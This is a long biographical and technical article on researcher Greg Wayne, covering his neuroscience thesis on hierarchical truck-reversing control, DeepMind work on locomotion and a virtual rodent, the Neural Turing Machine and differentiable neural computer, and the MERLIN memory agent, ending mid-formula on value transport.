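# Greg Wayne: From Neuroscience Training to Research at Google DeepMind

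## Neuroscience at Columbia and the control of simulated bodies

Greg Wayne is an artificial intelligence researcher who trained in neuroscience at Columbia University in New York and then joined DeepMind (now Google DeepMind), a London laboratory owned by Google. He helped build neural networks with an external memory and later co-led Project Astra, a prototype assistant that sees, hears and speaks. In his earliest work, on movement, he studied how one part of a real or artificial nervous system can direct another part that already has its own skills. He returned to this problem several times at DeepMind.

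Wayne received his doctorate from Columbia in 2013. The title page of his thesis, *Self-Modeling Neural Systems*, names no adviser, but in the acknowledgements he tells "Larry" how much fun it was to be his student. The theoretical neuroscientist Larry Abbott co-wrote the main chapter. Wayne also thanks Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, as "practically" an adviser in absentia. Wayne's entry in Neurotree, an online family tree of scientists, lists two 2014 papers from this period. He wrote one with Abbott, on hierarchical control, and the other with Ann Kennedy and others, on how an electric fish predicts the sensory consequences of its own motor commands.

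It is unclear exactly when Wayne joined DeepMind, but he was there by June 2016, when the preprint of Marblestone, Wayne and Kording's *Towards an integration of deep learning and neuroscience* (2016) listed his address as Google DeepMind in London. In 2017 MIT Technology Review put him on its list of innovators under 35. Garling's entry, *Gregory Wayne, 34*, cites a 2016 *Nature* paper on networks with an external memory and describes him as reusing the concepts behind brain structures when he designs machines.

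### Networks, gradients and forward models

A neural network is a mathematical function built from many simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the results, and applies a fixed function to the total. In a feedforward network, signals pass once from input to output. A recurrent network also feeds its activity back into itself, so it carries an internal state from one time step to the next.

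Training adjusts the network's weights to reduce a cost C, a number that measures how badly the network performs. Gradient descent calculates how much C would change if each weight w moved slightly, then shifts each weight a little in the direction that reduces C, replacing w with w − η·∂C/∂w, where η sets the step size. Backpropagation is the usual method of finding these derivatives. It works back from the output to the input or, for a process that unfolds in time, from the last time step to the first.

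In reinforcement learning, an agent (a system that observes an environment and chooses actions in it) tries variations on its behaviour, and the variations that bring more reward become more likely. The agent needs no description of how its environment works, but Wayne noted that it usually needs a very large number of trials.

He preferred to start from a forward model, a learned model that predicts what a system will do next when given a command. The system, which control engineers call the "plant", could be an arm, a truck or a factory. With this model, the controller, the network that issues the commands, can practise on predictions, and gradients can pass through the model to show which commands to change.

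Wayne also had a biological reason for the preference. In a 1983 experiment, surgeons swapped two of the nerves that control macaques' thumbs during grasping, and after healing the monkeys grasped as well as before. A learner that never separates what it wants to do from how its body responds would have to learn to grasp from scratch after the swap. Wayne took the monkeys' recovery as a hint that brains model their bodies, though he called the link between engineers' methods and such experiments "still very tenuous".

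### A truck in reverse

In his thesis, Wayne extended the idea of the forward model, reasoning that if the nervous system models the body, parts of the brain may also model one another. He and Abbott built a demonstration of hierarchical control, in which a high-level controller sets goals for a low-level controller that produces the movements. The task was to back an articulated truck across a field of obstacles to a distant target. Derrick Nguyen and Bernard Widrow had posed and solved a simpler version in 1989, with a nearby target and no obstacles.

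Reversing is harder than driving forward because any small angle between the cab and trailer grows if the driver holds the wheels straight. The simulated cab is 6 units long and the trailer 14, the truck moves 0.2 units per time step, and the target is 100 to 600 units away. The only control is the angle of the front wheels.

The low-level controller receives five numbers: the sine and cosine of the angle between cab and trailer, the distance to a nearby "sub-target", and the sine and cosine of the direction to it. Its single output is the wheel angle. It receives no information about obstacles. The high-level controller receives the cab-trailer angle, the distance and direction of the final target, and readings from 199 points on a grid that surrounds the truck and moves with it, reaching out to 150 units. A reading is 1 if the point lies inside an obstacle and 0 otherwise. The high-level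 controller outputs the distance and direction of a sub-target, which go to the low-level controller.

To choose good sub-targets, the high-level controller must be trained on their consequences, which depend on how the low-level controller responds. It therefore needs a forward model of the low-level controller. This model predicts the situation 72 time steps after a sub-target is issued. The low-level controller operates the truck itself, and its forward model predicts only 6 steps ahead.

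Training ran in the same way at both levels:

1. Wayne and Abbott issued random commands, recorded what followed, and trained the forward model on the results.
2. From a random starting position they took a first guess at a sequence of commands, such as keeping the wheels straight, and used the forward model to predict where it would lead.
3. They computed the total cost of the sequence, S = Σ L(s, m), where L scores each predicted situation s together with the command m that led to it. At the low level L grows with the distance and angle to the sub-target, with the effort of steering, and with any bend between cab and trailer beyond 60 degrees. At the high level it grows with distance to the final target and closeness to an obstacle, and it also penalises sub-targets that are too near or too far.
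4. Backpropagation through time showed how each command affected the total, and they adjusted the commands until the cost stopped falling.
5. The controller then learned to produce the first command of the finished sequence whenever it met that starting situation.

They discarded the later commands in each sequence because those were responses to situations that the forward model had only predicted, and training on them made the controller worse. Training the high level took two million examples for its forward model and half a million for its controller.

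The procedure makes control faster. Optimising one sequence took 1.3 seconds on average at the low level and 12.47 seconds at the high level, while the two trained controllers together needed a thousandth of a second. The forward models are not used after training. A low-level sequence of 15 commands covers 90 time steps, in which the truck travels about its own length. A high-level sequence has 10 commands and covers 720 time steps, in which the truck can travel nearly as far as the sensor grid reaches.

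In 100 trials, each with a new layout of 20 obstacles, the truck never hit one. It also completed 50 consecutive runs with 50 obstacles, although it had never trained with more than 20. Collisions increased only slowly as Wayne and Abbott raised the number of obstacles towards 75. They then let the obstacles drift at random, which had never happened in training. The truck still often reached the target, even when obstacles typically covered the width of the trailer in 9 time steps and the truck needed 30.

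These are good results for a simulated vehicle with one control and a constant speed. Wayne and Abbott did not train a single large network on the whole task for comparison, so it remains unclear whether the hierarchy was necessary.

### Learning without running time backwards

Few neuroscientists would accept the truck's training procedure as a description of a brain, and the second project in the thesis addresses three reasons Wayne found for this. Backpropagation through time needs a separate memory to store everything the plant did, and this memory grows with the length of the movement. The procedure also needs derivatives of the plant, which no network in the system calculates. Finally, it calculates the errors by stepping backwards through the stored record, but Wayne could recall no claim that neurons in the motor system retrace their activity in reverse.

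Wayne got around this by learning the plant's Jacobian, the table of its partial derivatives. Each entry gives the effect of a small change in one part of the current state or command on one part of the next state. He trained a network J, his "sensitivity model", to output the whole table. During training, he added a small random change δz to z, the state and command combined. This changes the forward model's prediction by F(z + δz) − F(z), while the table implies a change of J(z)·δz. Training reduces the squared difference between the two.

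Once J is known, the gradient calculation can run forwards in time, alongside the predicted movement. It continually updates a table G, whose entries dxᵢ/dΘⱼ measure how strongly each state variable xᵢ currently depends on each controller parameter Θⱼ. It does not need to store a history or work backwards through time.

Wayne tried the method on two standard problems: swinging up a pendulum with a motor too weak to lift it directly, and swinging up a pole on a moving cart. Once the models were in place, the controller succeeded on its first trial in both. He compared the pendulum result with that of a method by Kenji Doya, which needed about 20 trials. The comparison somewhat favors Wayne's method because his count excludes the 50 trials used to train the forward model, though Doya's method had the advantage of using the exact Jacobian.

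The construction still has some implausible elements. For convenience, Wayne used ordinary backpropagation to find the controller's own derivatives. Memory use no longer grows with time, but it grows steeply with the size of the network. The table G has an entry for every pairing of a state variable with a parameter, so for a recurrent network with n units and n² connections it holds n³ numbers.

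### Reusable movement at DeepMind

At DeepMind, Wayne moved from the truck to simulated bodies with many joints. In *Learning and Transfer of Modulated Locomotor Controllers* (2016), Nicolas Heess, Wayne and colleagues described the first step. Their low-level "spinal" controller runs fast and receives only information about the body's own posture and movement. They trained it on simple tasks, froze its weights, and attached a slower "cortical" controller that receives input from all the sensors and sends signals to the spinal one. The bodies were a swimming snake, a four-legged creature and a humanoid.

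This paper includes the comparison missing from the thesis. A single network trained from scratch failed on tasks that the two-part system learned, including tasks with rare rewards. The difference comes from exploration. Random signals to a controller that can already walk make the body wander and sometimes reach a goal, whereas random signals to untrained joints make it twitch. The paper cites Wayne and Abbott and uses their division of labour, but its high-level controller learns by reinforcement what its commands achieve, instead of relying on a forward model of the low-level controller.

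By 2019 enough such systems existed to compare them with animals. In *Hierarchical motor control in mammals and machines*, Merel, Botvinick and Wayne (2019) drew six design principles from the engineering work, and the truck already followed most of them. Its two controllers received different information (information factorisation) and minimised different costs (modular objectives). The high-level controller worked on a coarser time scale (temporal abstraction), and the networks stored the results of slow optimisation for quick reuse (amortised control). The fifth principle, partial autonomy, means that the low level can keep behaving sensibly without instructions. The sixth, multi-joint coordination, means that commands select patterns across the whole body instead of moving each joint separately, so it has no counterpart in a vehicle with one control.

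Josh Merel and his co-authors illustrated the sixth with a system trained on motion-capture recordings of people. A separate network learned to reproduce each snippet, and a larger network then learned to reproduce them all, using a compact code for each kind of movement. A high-level controller could then learn new tasks by choosing codes.

The best evidence for partial autonomy comes from animals that have lost part of the brain. A cat whose cortex has been removed can still walk. In the first days after the operation, it pushes its head against the wall when it reaches a corner, but later it turns aside as soon as its whiskers touch something. Rats with damage to the motor cortex crossed a stable obstacle course normally but failed to adapt quickly when something on it moved unexpectedly. Lower centres can therefore do a great deal alone, at least in these species, but removing the motor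 cortex leaves monkeys partly paralysed.

### A virtual rat and real recordings

Lesion studies show which parts of the brain a behaviour needs, but reveal little about what those parts compute. To investigate this, Merel, Wayne and others at DeepMind worked with Bence Ölveczky's group at Harvard, which records brain activity in freely moving rats. In *Deep neuroethology of a virtual rodent*, Merel, Aldarondo and colleagues (2019) trained a network to control a simulated rat in four tasks, then examined it with methods from neuroscience. They found that some of the network's internal activity reflected the strategy for a particular task, while some reflected the movements themselves, whatever the task.

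The comparison with real brains came five years later in *A virtual rodent predicts the structure of neural activity across behaviours* (Aldarondo, Merel et al., 2024), a *Nature* paper with ten authors, including Wayne and Matthew Botvinick. The paper used an inverse dynamics model, the reverse of a forward model. It takes the present state and a desired future state and produces the command that leads from one to the other. The Harvard Gazette (2024) gave the example of reaching for a cup of coffee, where the brain works out a path for the arm and then translates it into motor commands.

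The team filmed rats in a circular arena with six cameras while electrodes recorded neurons in the motor cortex or in the sensorimotor striatum, a deeper region involved in movement. They recorded three rats for each region and collected 607 hours of data. Software tracked 23 points on each rat's body and fitted a skeleton to them. The team took 847 five-second clips from the recordings and used reinforcement learning to train a network to make a simulated rat copy them. Fifty times a second, the network received the real rat's movements over the next fraction of a second and the current state of the simulated body, and output forces for 38 joints. The reward depended on how closely the simulated rat matched the real one. The trained network also copied movements outside the training clips, so the researchers could run it on the entire data set.

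They then tried to predict when each real neuron would fire, using either measurements of the rat's movement or the activity inside the network. The rat's pose was the best predictor among the movement measurements, but the network's activity did better in both brain regions, even though the simulated rat's movements strayed slightly from the real one's. A separate test of how much the neurons' responses differed between behaviours gave the same ranking. When the researchers changed the mass of the simulated body or its head, imitation often got worse, and so did the predictions for many versions of the network. That suggests the match between the network and the neurons is related to the physics of a rat's body.

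*Author Correction* (Aldarondo, Merel and colleagues, 2025) reports that a bug in the code that sorted the electrical signals made the neuron counts in the original article too low. The corrected totals are 2,654 neurons in the striatum, up from 1,249, and 1,177 in the motor cortex, up from 843. The findings held after reanalysis, with effects of similar size.

Good prediction does not prove that the two regions compute inverse dynamics, and in the 2024 paper the researchers claim only that the data are consistent with it. The experiment also provides less evidence about hierarchy than its setting might suggest, because the researchers deliberately chose the simplest controller that could do the job and took its goals from recordings instead of a high-level controller. The same layer of that network gave the best predictions for both regions, so how the cortex and striatum differ in function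 remains open. The result supports Wayne's early idea that brains contain internal models more than his idea that those models are stacked in levels.

### How brains might learn

In 2016, Adam Marblestone, Wayne and Konrad Kording offered three hypotheses as a general answer to how a brain would acquire such models. First, the brain optimises cost functions, much as machine learning does. Second, it has many cost functions, which differ between brain regions and change as the animal develops. Third, optimisation takes place within specialised structures suited to the problems an animal has to solve.

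The published version, *Toward an Integration of Deep Learning and Neuroscience*, uses the spinal cord as one example. The cord handles fast signals from the muscles, and neuroscientists generally assume that it learns to do so using its own cost function. The rest of the brain then has a simpler body to control. The cord corresponds to the truck's low-level controller.

Marblestone restated the argument years later in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who asked how people learn so much from so little data compared with large language models. The first part of the transcript is headed "The brain's secret sauce is the reward functions, not the architecture". Machine learning tends to use one simple objective, such as predicting the next word, and Marblestone suggests that evolution gave the brain many specific ones. The 2016 version of the argument gave varied cost functions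 and specialised structures similar weight, whereas the interview puts more emphasis on the cost functions.

The first hypothesis is the most open to challenge of the three. To optimise a cost, a brain must find out which of its connections to change, and in his thesis Wayne had listed three objections to the standard method for doing this over time. Merel and colleagues conceded that the part of the theory most open to dispute is whether the motor system optimises an objective, and which one. They also noted that the theory allows many things to count as an objective. The hypothesis is hard to refute until someone specifies the cost function for a given brain region and tests it.

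The sensitivity model offered one possible mechanism, but only for small problems. The thesis also proposes another, which Wayne introduced as radical. A computer can run any algorithm because it combines a simple processor with a memory it can read and write. Wayne argued that if the brain has a memory of that kind, it could run the suspect algorithms "as software, not hardware", without special wiring.

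## Neural networks with an external memory

At DeepMind, Wayne helped to give artificial networks a memory they could read and write, working with Alex Graves and Ivo Danihelka.

A recurrent network uses one internal state of fixed size for both storage and computation, so each leaves less room for the other. A new input can disturb what the state already holds. Storing more requires a larger network, and the number of connections grows with the square of the state's size. Many of the best recurrent networks of the time used long short-term memory (LSTM), a design with gates that control when the state takes in new information. LSTM networks keep information for longer, but their connections grow at the same rate.

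Computers avoid the problem by separating the processor from the memory. An engineer can add memory without changing the processor, and a program can run the same procedure on whatever values are stored at an address.

### The Neural Turing Machine

Graves, Wayne and Danihelka (2014), in *Neural Turing Machines*, connected a neural network to a memory matrix, which is a table of numbers. In their experiments, the matrix had 128 rows, or slots, of 20 numbers each. A controller network receives the input and what it last read from memory, and its outputs direct one or more read and write heads. Each head divides its attention among all the slots, giving each a share between 0 and 1, and the shares add up to 1.

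One way to set the shares is by similarity. The controller produces a key k, a list of numbers as long as a slot, and a key strength β. The share of slot i is then

w(i) = exp(β·K(k, M(i))) / Σⱼ exp(β·K(k, M(j)))

where M(i) is the content of slot i and K is cosine similarity, which is 1 for two lists that point in the same direction and 0 for two at right angles. Take a memory of three slots with two numbers each, the key (1, 0) and a strength of 5:

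| Slot | Content | Similarity to key | exp(5 × similarity) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 1.0 | 148.4 | 0.876 |
| 2 | (0, 1) | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.006 |
| 3 | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.6 | 20.1 | 0.118 |

Reading returns the average of the slots, weighted by their shares: r = Σ w(i)·M(i). Here r is about (0.95, 0.10), which is close to slot 1 with a small contribution from slot 3. A strength of 10 would raise slot 1's share to 0.98, while a strength of 1 would lower it to 0.49, so the read would return a mixture.

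Similarity is little help when the content is arbitrary. A procedure that multiplies x by y has to find both numbers whatever their values are, so it needs to know where they are. The Neural Turing Machine therefore has a way to move by position, which works in three steps:

1. A gate g, between 0 and 1, blends the new similarity shares with the head's shares from the previous time step. At g = 0 the head ignores similarity and starts from where it was.
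2. The controller assigns probabilities to moving back one slot, staying put or moving forward one, and the shares rotate accordingly, wrapping round at the end of the table.
3. An uncertain shift smears the shares over neighbouring slots, so the head sharpens them by raising each to a power γ of at least 1 and dividing by the total.

In the example, a full step forward would move the 0.876 share from slot 1 to slot 2, and the head would read about (0.12, 0.88).

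A write head erases and then adds. It changes each slot M(i) to M(i)·(1 − w(i)·e) + w(i)·a, where w(i) is the slot's share, e is an erase list with entries between 0 and 1, and a is an add list. A slot with a share of 0 does not change. If the share and all the erase entries are 1, the new content completely replaces the old.

This blurring makes training possible. If the controller had to name one exact address, a small change in its weights would usually leave the address unchanged and occasionally flip it to another, so gradient descent would have no slope to follow. With soft shares, a small change in the key slightly changes the shares, the reading and the error, so backpropagation can carry the error back through every read and write to the controller. If the right answer in the example had been in slot 3, the gradient would have turned the key towards (0.6, 0.8).

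### Copying past the training length

In the main test, a network received a sequence of random eight-bit patterns followed by an end marker, then had to copy the sequence with no further input. Training sequences had between 1 and 20 patterns. An ordinary LSTM network learned to copy these almost perfectly, but its accuracy fell quickly on longer sequences. The Neural Turing Machine copied sequences of 30 and 50 patterns with very few mistakes. At 120 patterns, near the limit of its 128 memory slots, it repeated one pattern and so produced every later pattern one place late. Its feedforward version had 17,162 adjustable parameters, compared with about 1.35 million for the LSTM network.

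Graves and colleagues could see how it worked by looking at the shares. The write head put each pattern in the next slot along, then the read head went back to the start and stepped through the same slots in order, much like a loop a programmer would write. In a recall task, the network was given a list of items and then had to output the one that followed a given item. The Neural Turing Machine reached almost zero error within about 30,000 training episodes, while the LSTM network had not reached that level after a million.

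The learned programs had limits, however. When the network had to repeat a sequence more than ten times, the maximum in training, it kept copying but failed to track the number of repeats. From the twelfth repeat onwards, it produced the end marker after every copy.

### The differentiable neural computer

Storing sequences in neighbouring slots also caused problems. One block of data could overwrite another, the network could not free a slot for reuse, and it lost the order in which it had written data whenever the write head jumped. Graves, Wayne and colleagues (2016) presented a successor, the differentiable neural computer (DNC), in the *Nature* paper *Hybrid computing using a neural network with dynamic external memory*. The DNC kept lookup by similarity but replaced lookup by position with two new mechanisms.

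The memory allocation system tracks each slot's usage as a number between 0 and 1. Writing to a slot raises its usage, and the controller can lower it after a read. For new content, the system ranks the slots from least to most used. Each slot's share of the write is (1 minus its usage) multiplied by the usages of all the slots ranked before it. Usages of 0.1, 0.5 and 1 give shares of 0.9, 0.05 and 0, so nearly all of the new content goes to the least-used slot.

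A second table, L, records the order in which the network wrote to its memory slots, with an entry for every pair of slots. L[i, j] is close to 1 if the network wrote to slot i straight after slot j. Multiplying a head's current shares by L moves its attention to whatever the network wrote next, and multiplying by the transpose of L moves it to whatever the network wrote just before. This lets the network read a sequence in order even when its items are scattered across the memory.

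The DNC's first test was bAbI, a set of 20 kinds of computer-generated question about short stories. In a typical story, John picks up a football in the playground, and the question is where the football is. One DNC, trained on all 20 kinds together, answered 3.8% of questions wrongly and failed two kinds, meaning it got more than 5% of those questions wrong. The best earlier system trained this way answered 7.5% wrongly and failed six kinds.

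The next tests used graphs, which are sets of points joined by labelled links. The researchers trained the DNC only on random graphs of growing complexity, then tested it on real or realistic ones without retraining. For the London Underground, they gave it a list of connections between interchange stations in the central zone. Given a starting station and seven lines to follow, it named the right stations 98.8% of the time. Finding a shortest route of four steps was much harder. It succeeded in 55.3% of cases, even though it could choose only real connections from its current station. On an invented family tree, it answered 81.8% of questions about four-step relations correctly, such as the identity of Freya's maternal great uncle. It had to infer the definitions of these relations from the right answers during training. The best LSTM network averaged only 37% on the first and easiest lesson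 of the route-following task.

The researchers used reinforcement learning to train networks on the block puzzle, which they named Mini-SHRDLU after a program from around 1970. The board was three squares by three, with up to six numbered blocks. The network first received several goals, each a set of conditions such as "block 6 below block 2", and was then told which one to carry out. Across 20 training runs of each network, only the DNC completed the whole series of lessons. The researchers also trained a simple classifier to predict the DNC's first move from what it had stored about the goal, often many steps before it could act. The classifier was right 89% of the time, compared with 17% for guessing from how common each move was. Graves and colleagues concluded that the DNC had learned to plan. The result is good evidence for planning but not proof, because the network may not use the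 information that a classifier finds in its memory.

The *Nature* paper is also the best record of Wayne's part in the work. It lists him and Graves as equal contributors, and its statement of contributions reads "A.G. and G.W. conceived the project". Both are also credited with every other kind of research work listed, from building the networks to writing the paper, except contributing ideas, which is credited only to others. Danihelka is credited with building networks and tasks and with contributing ideas. The 2014 paper does not specify what each of its three authors contributed.

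Wayne's interest in the brain shows in how he and Graves explained the DNC. The *Nature* paper attributes the design mainly to computational needs, but compares the DNC's fast writing to how synapses in the hippocampus, a region needed for memories of events, can strengthen after a single experience. In their blog post *Differentiable neural computers*, Wayne and Graves (2016) hoped that the DNC would offer neuroscience "a new metaphor". None of the experiments tested whether brains have this kind of memory, and the networks learned by backpropagation through time, a procedure that Wayne had doubted brains use.

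### The cost of touching every slot

Soft access uses a lot of computing resources because every read and write involves the whole memory. Training uses even more, since backpropagation through time needs the memory's contents at every step. Rae, Hunt and colleagues, including Wayne, Graves, Danihelka and Timothy Lillicrap, measured this in *Scaling Memory-Augmented Neural Networks with Sparse Reads and Writes* (2016). Training a Neural Turing Machine on a 100-step sequence took about 30 mebibytes of computer memory with 64 memory slots, and 29 gibibytes with 64,000.

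Their answer, Sparse Access Memory, reads only the few slots most similar to the key, typically four or eight, and gives all other slots zero weight. An index of approximate nearest neighbours finds those slots without checking every one, so search time grows with the logarithm of the number of slots. The system writes to the slots it has just read or to the one unused for longest. At each step it saves only the changes to the memory, rather than a full copy, and undoes them one by one during the backward pass. With a million slots, one forward and backward pass took 7 milliseconds instead of 12 seconds. At 64,000 slots, the 100-step run needed 7.8 mebibytes, on top of the 53 used to set up the memory.

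The approximation did not seem to harm learning. In its best run, a sparse version of the DNC failed only one kind of bAbI question, and it averaged 6.4% errors over 15 runs, compared with 12.8% for the full DNC. After training on a recall task with sequences of up to 10,000 steps, Sparse Access Memory still did much better than chance on sequences of 200,000 steps.

### Unreliable training

These networks were also difficult to train. Zhang, Yu and Zhou (2015), in *Structured Memory for Neural Turing Machines*, found that training often went well with a small memory but was difficult with a large one. DeepMind released no code for the original machine, and several public versions failed during training when their gradients stopped being valid numbers. Collier and Beel (2018), in *Implementing Neural Turing Machines*, traced much of the difficulty to the memory's initial values, which the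 2014 paper had not specified. Five of the seven public versions they examined used random values, but their own network failed to learn copying in the time allowed when its memory started that way. Filling the memory with a tiny constant worked on all three tasks they tried.

The DNC was erratic too. Its 3.8% on bAbI came from the best of 20 runs, and the average was 16.7%, with a standard deviation of 7.6 points. Csordás and Schmidhuber (2019), in *Improving Differentiable Neural Computers Through Memory Masking, De-allocation, and Link Distribution Sharpness*, found three faults in the design:

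- The similarity lookup compares the key with the whole slot, including the part that the network is trying to retrieve and so cannot know.
- Freeing a slot lowers its usage but leaves the old content in place, where later lookups can still find it.
- The record of writing order gets blurrier each time a head follows it.

Their best version fixed the first two and cut the average error to 9.5%. Later variants reduced it further, and *A Brain-inspired Memory Transformation based Differentiable Neural Computer for Reasoning-based Question Answering* (2023) reports an average of 2.5%. Unreliable training could therefore be largely fixed, at least on this benchmark, but by then most of the field had moved to a different design.

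### Transformers and the same soft lookup

The transformer, introduced in 2017, is the architecture behind today's large language models. Its central operation, attention, is very close to the lookup in the worked example. Each token (a word or piece of a word) produces a query q, a key k and a value v. The model compares the current query with the key of each token so far, turns the scores into shares that add up to 1, and returns the weighted average of the values:

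output = Σᵢ softmax(q·kᵢ/√d)·vᵢ

Softmax is the same step of taking exponentials and dividing by their sum, and d is the length of the key. The Neural Turing Machine and the transformer both draw on work on attention in machine translation, which the 2014 Neural Turing Machine paper lists among its precursors and which was published the same year. Their resemblance therefore does not mean that the transformer derives from the Neural Turing Machine.

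Unlike the DNC, a transformer keeps keys and values separate, which avoids the first of the faults that Csordás and Schmidhuber found in the DNC. A transformer also adds a key and a value for each new token and never erases them, so its memory grows with the text, whereas the Neural Turing Machine rewrites a table of fixed size.

The most important difference was probably training speed. A Neural Turing Machine has to finish each step before starting the next, because what it reads affects what it does afterwards. During training, a transformer can process all the positions in a text at once, which suits modern chips. Faria and Candido Junior (2026), in *Parallelizable Neural Turing Machines*, give this sequential dependence as the main reason that memory-augmented networks have been hard to scale. Sparse Access Memory greatly reduced the computation needed for each step, but the steps still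 had to run in order.

### Learned memory in 2026

Faria and Candido Junior tried to remove that need. In their version, head movements depend only on the current input, not on earlier reads, so a computer can calculate many steps in parallel. They had to give up lookup by similarity, the part of the design closest to attention, and keep only movement by position. The new network trained up to ten times faster than a stabilised version of the original and solved all their tasks perfectly, including at lengths not used in training. The tasks were synthetic problems such as memorising sequences and basic arithmetic, so it is unclear whether the design would work for language.

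Other researchers add a memory to the transformer to deal with its growing store. In *Titan-Llama*, Pan and Behrouz (2026) limited attention in the first four layers of a small Llama language model to the current segment of text, and added a small neural network to represent everything earlier. At the end of each segment, a step of gradient descent trains this network to map the segment's keys to their values, so the memory is held in the network's weights. On QuALITY, a test of questions about long texts, accuracy rose from 23.87% with the shortened attention alone to 40.51% with the memory. Compressing the earlier text still loses detail. In a test with several queries about a text of 32,000 tokens, the model scored 34.5%, compared with 83.5% for full attention.

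Some designs do not use soft addressing. *Reasoning with Context Management and External Memory* (2026) describes a language model that learns to issue read and write commands as part of its reasoning. Each command names an exact address, and ordinary software executes it. *Modular Neural Computer* (2026) also drops learning and specifies its modules by hand to get exact results.

The original idea of a table that a network learns to address is also still in use. *Consolidator* (2026) credits the Neural Turing Machine and the DNC with establishing it, and builds a memory that learns to revise conflicting information stored at one address. After the DNC, Wayne put an external memory inside MERLIN, an agent that has to remember what it has seen.

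## Agents that remember and agents that follow instructions

In the DNC's tests, nearly everything the network received was worth storing. But an agent moving through a building sees mostly useless images and has to keep the few that will matter later. *Unsupervised Predictive Memory in a Goal-Directed Agent* (Wayne, Hung and colleagues, 2018) introduced MERLIN (Memory, RL, and Inference Network) to do this. Wayne conceived the project with Timothy Lillicrap. The two went on to lead DeepMind's work on agents that follow instructions, with Josh Abramson as a technical lead.

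### Why reward is a poor teacher of memory

Reinforcement learning usually changes an agent's weights θ by a rule of this form:

Δθ ∝ Σₜ Rₜ · ∇ log π(aₜ | hₜ)

Here π(aₜ | hₜ) is the probability of the action taken at time t, given the network's internal state hₜ, and Rₜ is the total reward from then until the end. The rule strengthens whatever the network did before a large reward, including what it put in memory. This is a very indirect way to learn what to store. For example, an agent may need to find a doorway it passed a minute earlier. The reward shows only whether the last few turns went well, so the network has to discover by trial and error that a record of the doorway would have helped.

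Often the error signal doesn't reach the point when the agent stored the information, because engineers limit backpropagation through time to short windows so that it has less data to store. In MERLIN's three-dimensional tasks, the window was 20 steps, or 1.3 seconds, while the longest task lasted six minutes. Wayne and his co-authors imagined an agent that must recall something from 24 hours earlier. Training its memory end to end would require storing the network's states for the full day. They considered this impractical for a computer and, as Wayne had argued in his thesis, implausible for a brain.

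### Learning a memory by prediction

MERLIN has two parts, a memory-based predictor and a policy, the network that chooses actions. At each time step they do the following:

1. The predictor reads its memory and predicts the next "state variable", a list of 200 numbers that summarises the agent's situation. It uses earlier state variables and actions, so it works as a forward model.
2. The new observation arrives: an image, the agent's own speed, its last action and reward, and sometimes a text instruction. The predictor uses it to correct the prediction.
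3. Decoder networks try to rebuild the observation from the corrected list. Another network uses the list to predict how much reward is still to come.
4. The policy receives the list, reads from the memory and chooses an action.
5. The predictor stores the list in a row of an external memory, a simplified version of the DNC's.

The predictor's training loss adds the errors from the third step to a term D(q‖p), which measures how far the corrected distribution q is from the predicted distribution p. The first part makes the state variable keep what the agent saw, compressed from roughly 10,000 numbers into 200. The second part makes the predictions agree with what happens next. The predictor can therefore learn at every time step, whether or not the agent receives a reward.

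The reward prediction determines which information is kept during compression. The idea comes from Mark Gluck and Catherine Myers, who proposed in 1993 that the hippocampus compresses what an animal senses and then reconstructs it together with the expected reward. When the researchers gave this prediction very little weight, the state variables became insensitive to reward, and when they gave it too much, information from the other senses faded. Both settings hurt performance. Wayne also discussed such exchanges between neuroscience and AI publicly, as one of five interviewees in the episode on the two fields that opened DeepMind's *The Podcast* (2019).

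The policy can read the memory but not write to it, and its errors send no gradients back into the predictor. The researchers blocked these gradients to find out whether an agent needs them to flow from a decision back to the storage of information. They found that it does not, and removing the block made little difference to performance. Reward still influences the memory, because the predictor learns to forecast reward.

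MERLIN also adds to each memory row a running summary of what happened afterwards. In one task, the agent had to learn which unfamiliar objects were good and which were bad. A simple classifier could tell whether an object was good or bad 93% of the time using the summary attached to a memory of approaching it, compared with 63% using the original state variable alone.

### Mazes and a card game

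The main comparison used two agents trained entirely by reward. One had only an LSTM network, and the other also had an external memory like MERLIN's. In the navigation tasks, an agent had 90 seconds in a new maze to reach a goal as often as possible, and the simulator moved the agent to a random place after each visit. The table gives the average number of visits to the goal.

| | Standard maze | No skyline to steer by | Larger maze | Doors that open and close |
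|---|---|---|---|---|
| MERLIN | 40 | 29 | 24 | 32 |
| LSTM agent | 24 | 24 | 11 | 19 |
| LSTM agent with external memory | 24 | 24 | 11 | 19 |
| Professional game testers | 31 | 29 | 19 | 24 |

The second and third rows are identical, so on these tasks an external memory did not help an agent that learned from reward alone. A training window ten times as long did help that agent, but the agent then needed much more training and still scored below MERLIN. The human figures come from two testers with 15 minutes of practice on each task, so they are only a rough standard.

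MERLIN's three read heads came to read different kinds of memories without being instructed to. One read memories of places just ahead, another read memories of the goal, and the third switched between memories of landmarks on the way, particularly doorways near the goal.

The other task was the children's card game Memory, with eight pairs of pictures face down on a four-by-four grid. An agent could turn over one card at a time and scored a point for turning over a matching pair in succession. It had 24 moves, the most that a perfect player would need. MERLIN found an optimal strategy, but neither comparison agent could solve the game. The training window covered the whole episode in this task, so the window's length cannot explain their failure. Wayne and colleagues also tried an agent built on the full DNC, but only in this game, because the computation it required grew with the square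 of the number of time steps.

### Credit for an early action

MERLIN's predictor stores what the agent happens to see, but the agent may first have to look for something. Suppose it must find a coloured square, then spend 30 seconds collecting apples, and finally pick the matching colour. The search brings no immediate reward, so training does little to reinforce it.

Reinforcement learning usually makes this worse by discounting future rewards. It multiplies a reward n steps away by γⁿ, where γ is a little below 1. With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away keeps 37% of its value, and one 500 steps away keeps 0.66%. At 15 steps a second, 500 steps is about 33 seconds. If the prize is that far away when the agent should start to search, its 10 points count for less than 0.07.

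An agent could simply not discount, but then every apple it collects in between counts as a consequence of the search. Hung, Lillicrap and colleagues (2018), in *Optimizing Agent Behavior over Long Time Scales by Transporting Value*, estimated the effect on learning as

signal-to-noise ratio ≈ ‖E[Δθ]‖² / (Var[apple reward] · C + V₀)

where E[Δθ] is the average weight update, C does not depend on the rewards, and V₀ is the variance that the updates would have without the apples. When the apple reward varies a lot, the useful part of the update disappears in the noise. Hung, Lillicrap, Abramson and Wayne contributed equally to the work.

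Their method uses the agent's own memory to skip the interval. To predict its reward in the last phase, the agent learns to look up the relevant moment from the first. Whenever such a read is strong enough, the algorithm changes the reward recorded for the earlier moment t:

rₜ ← rₜ + α · w(t) · V

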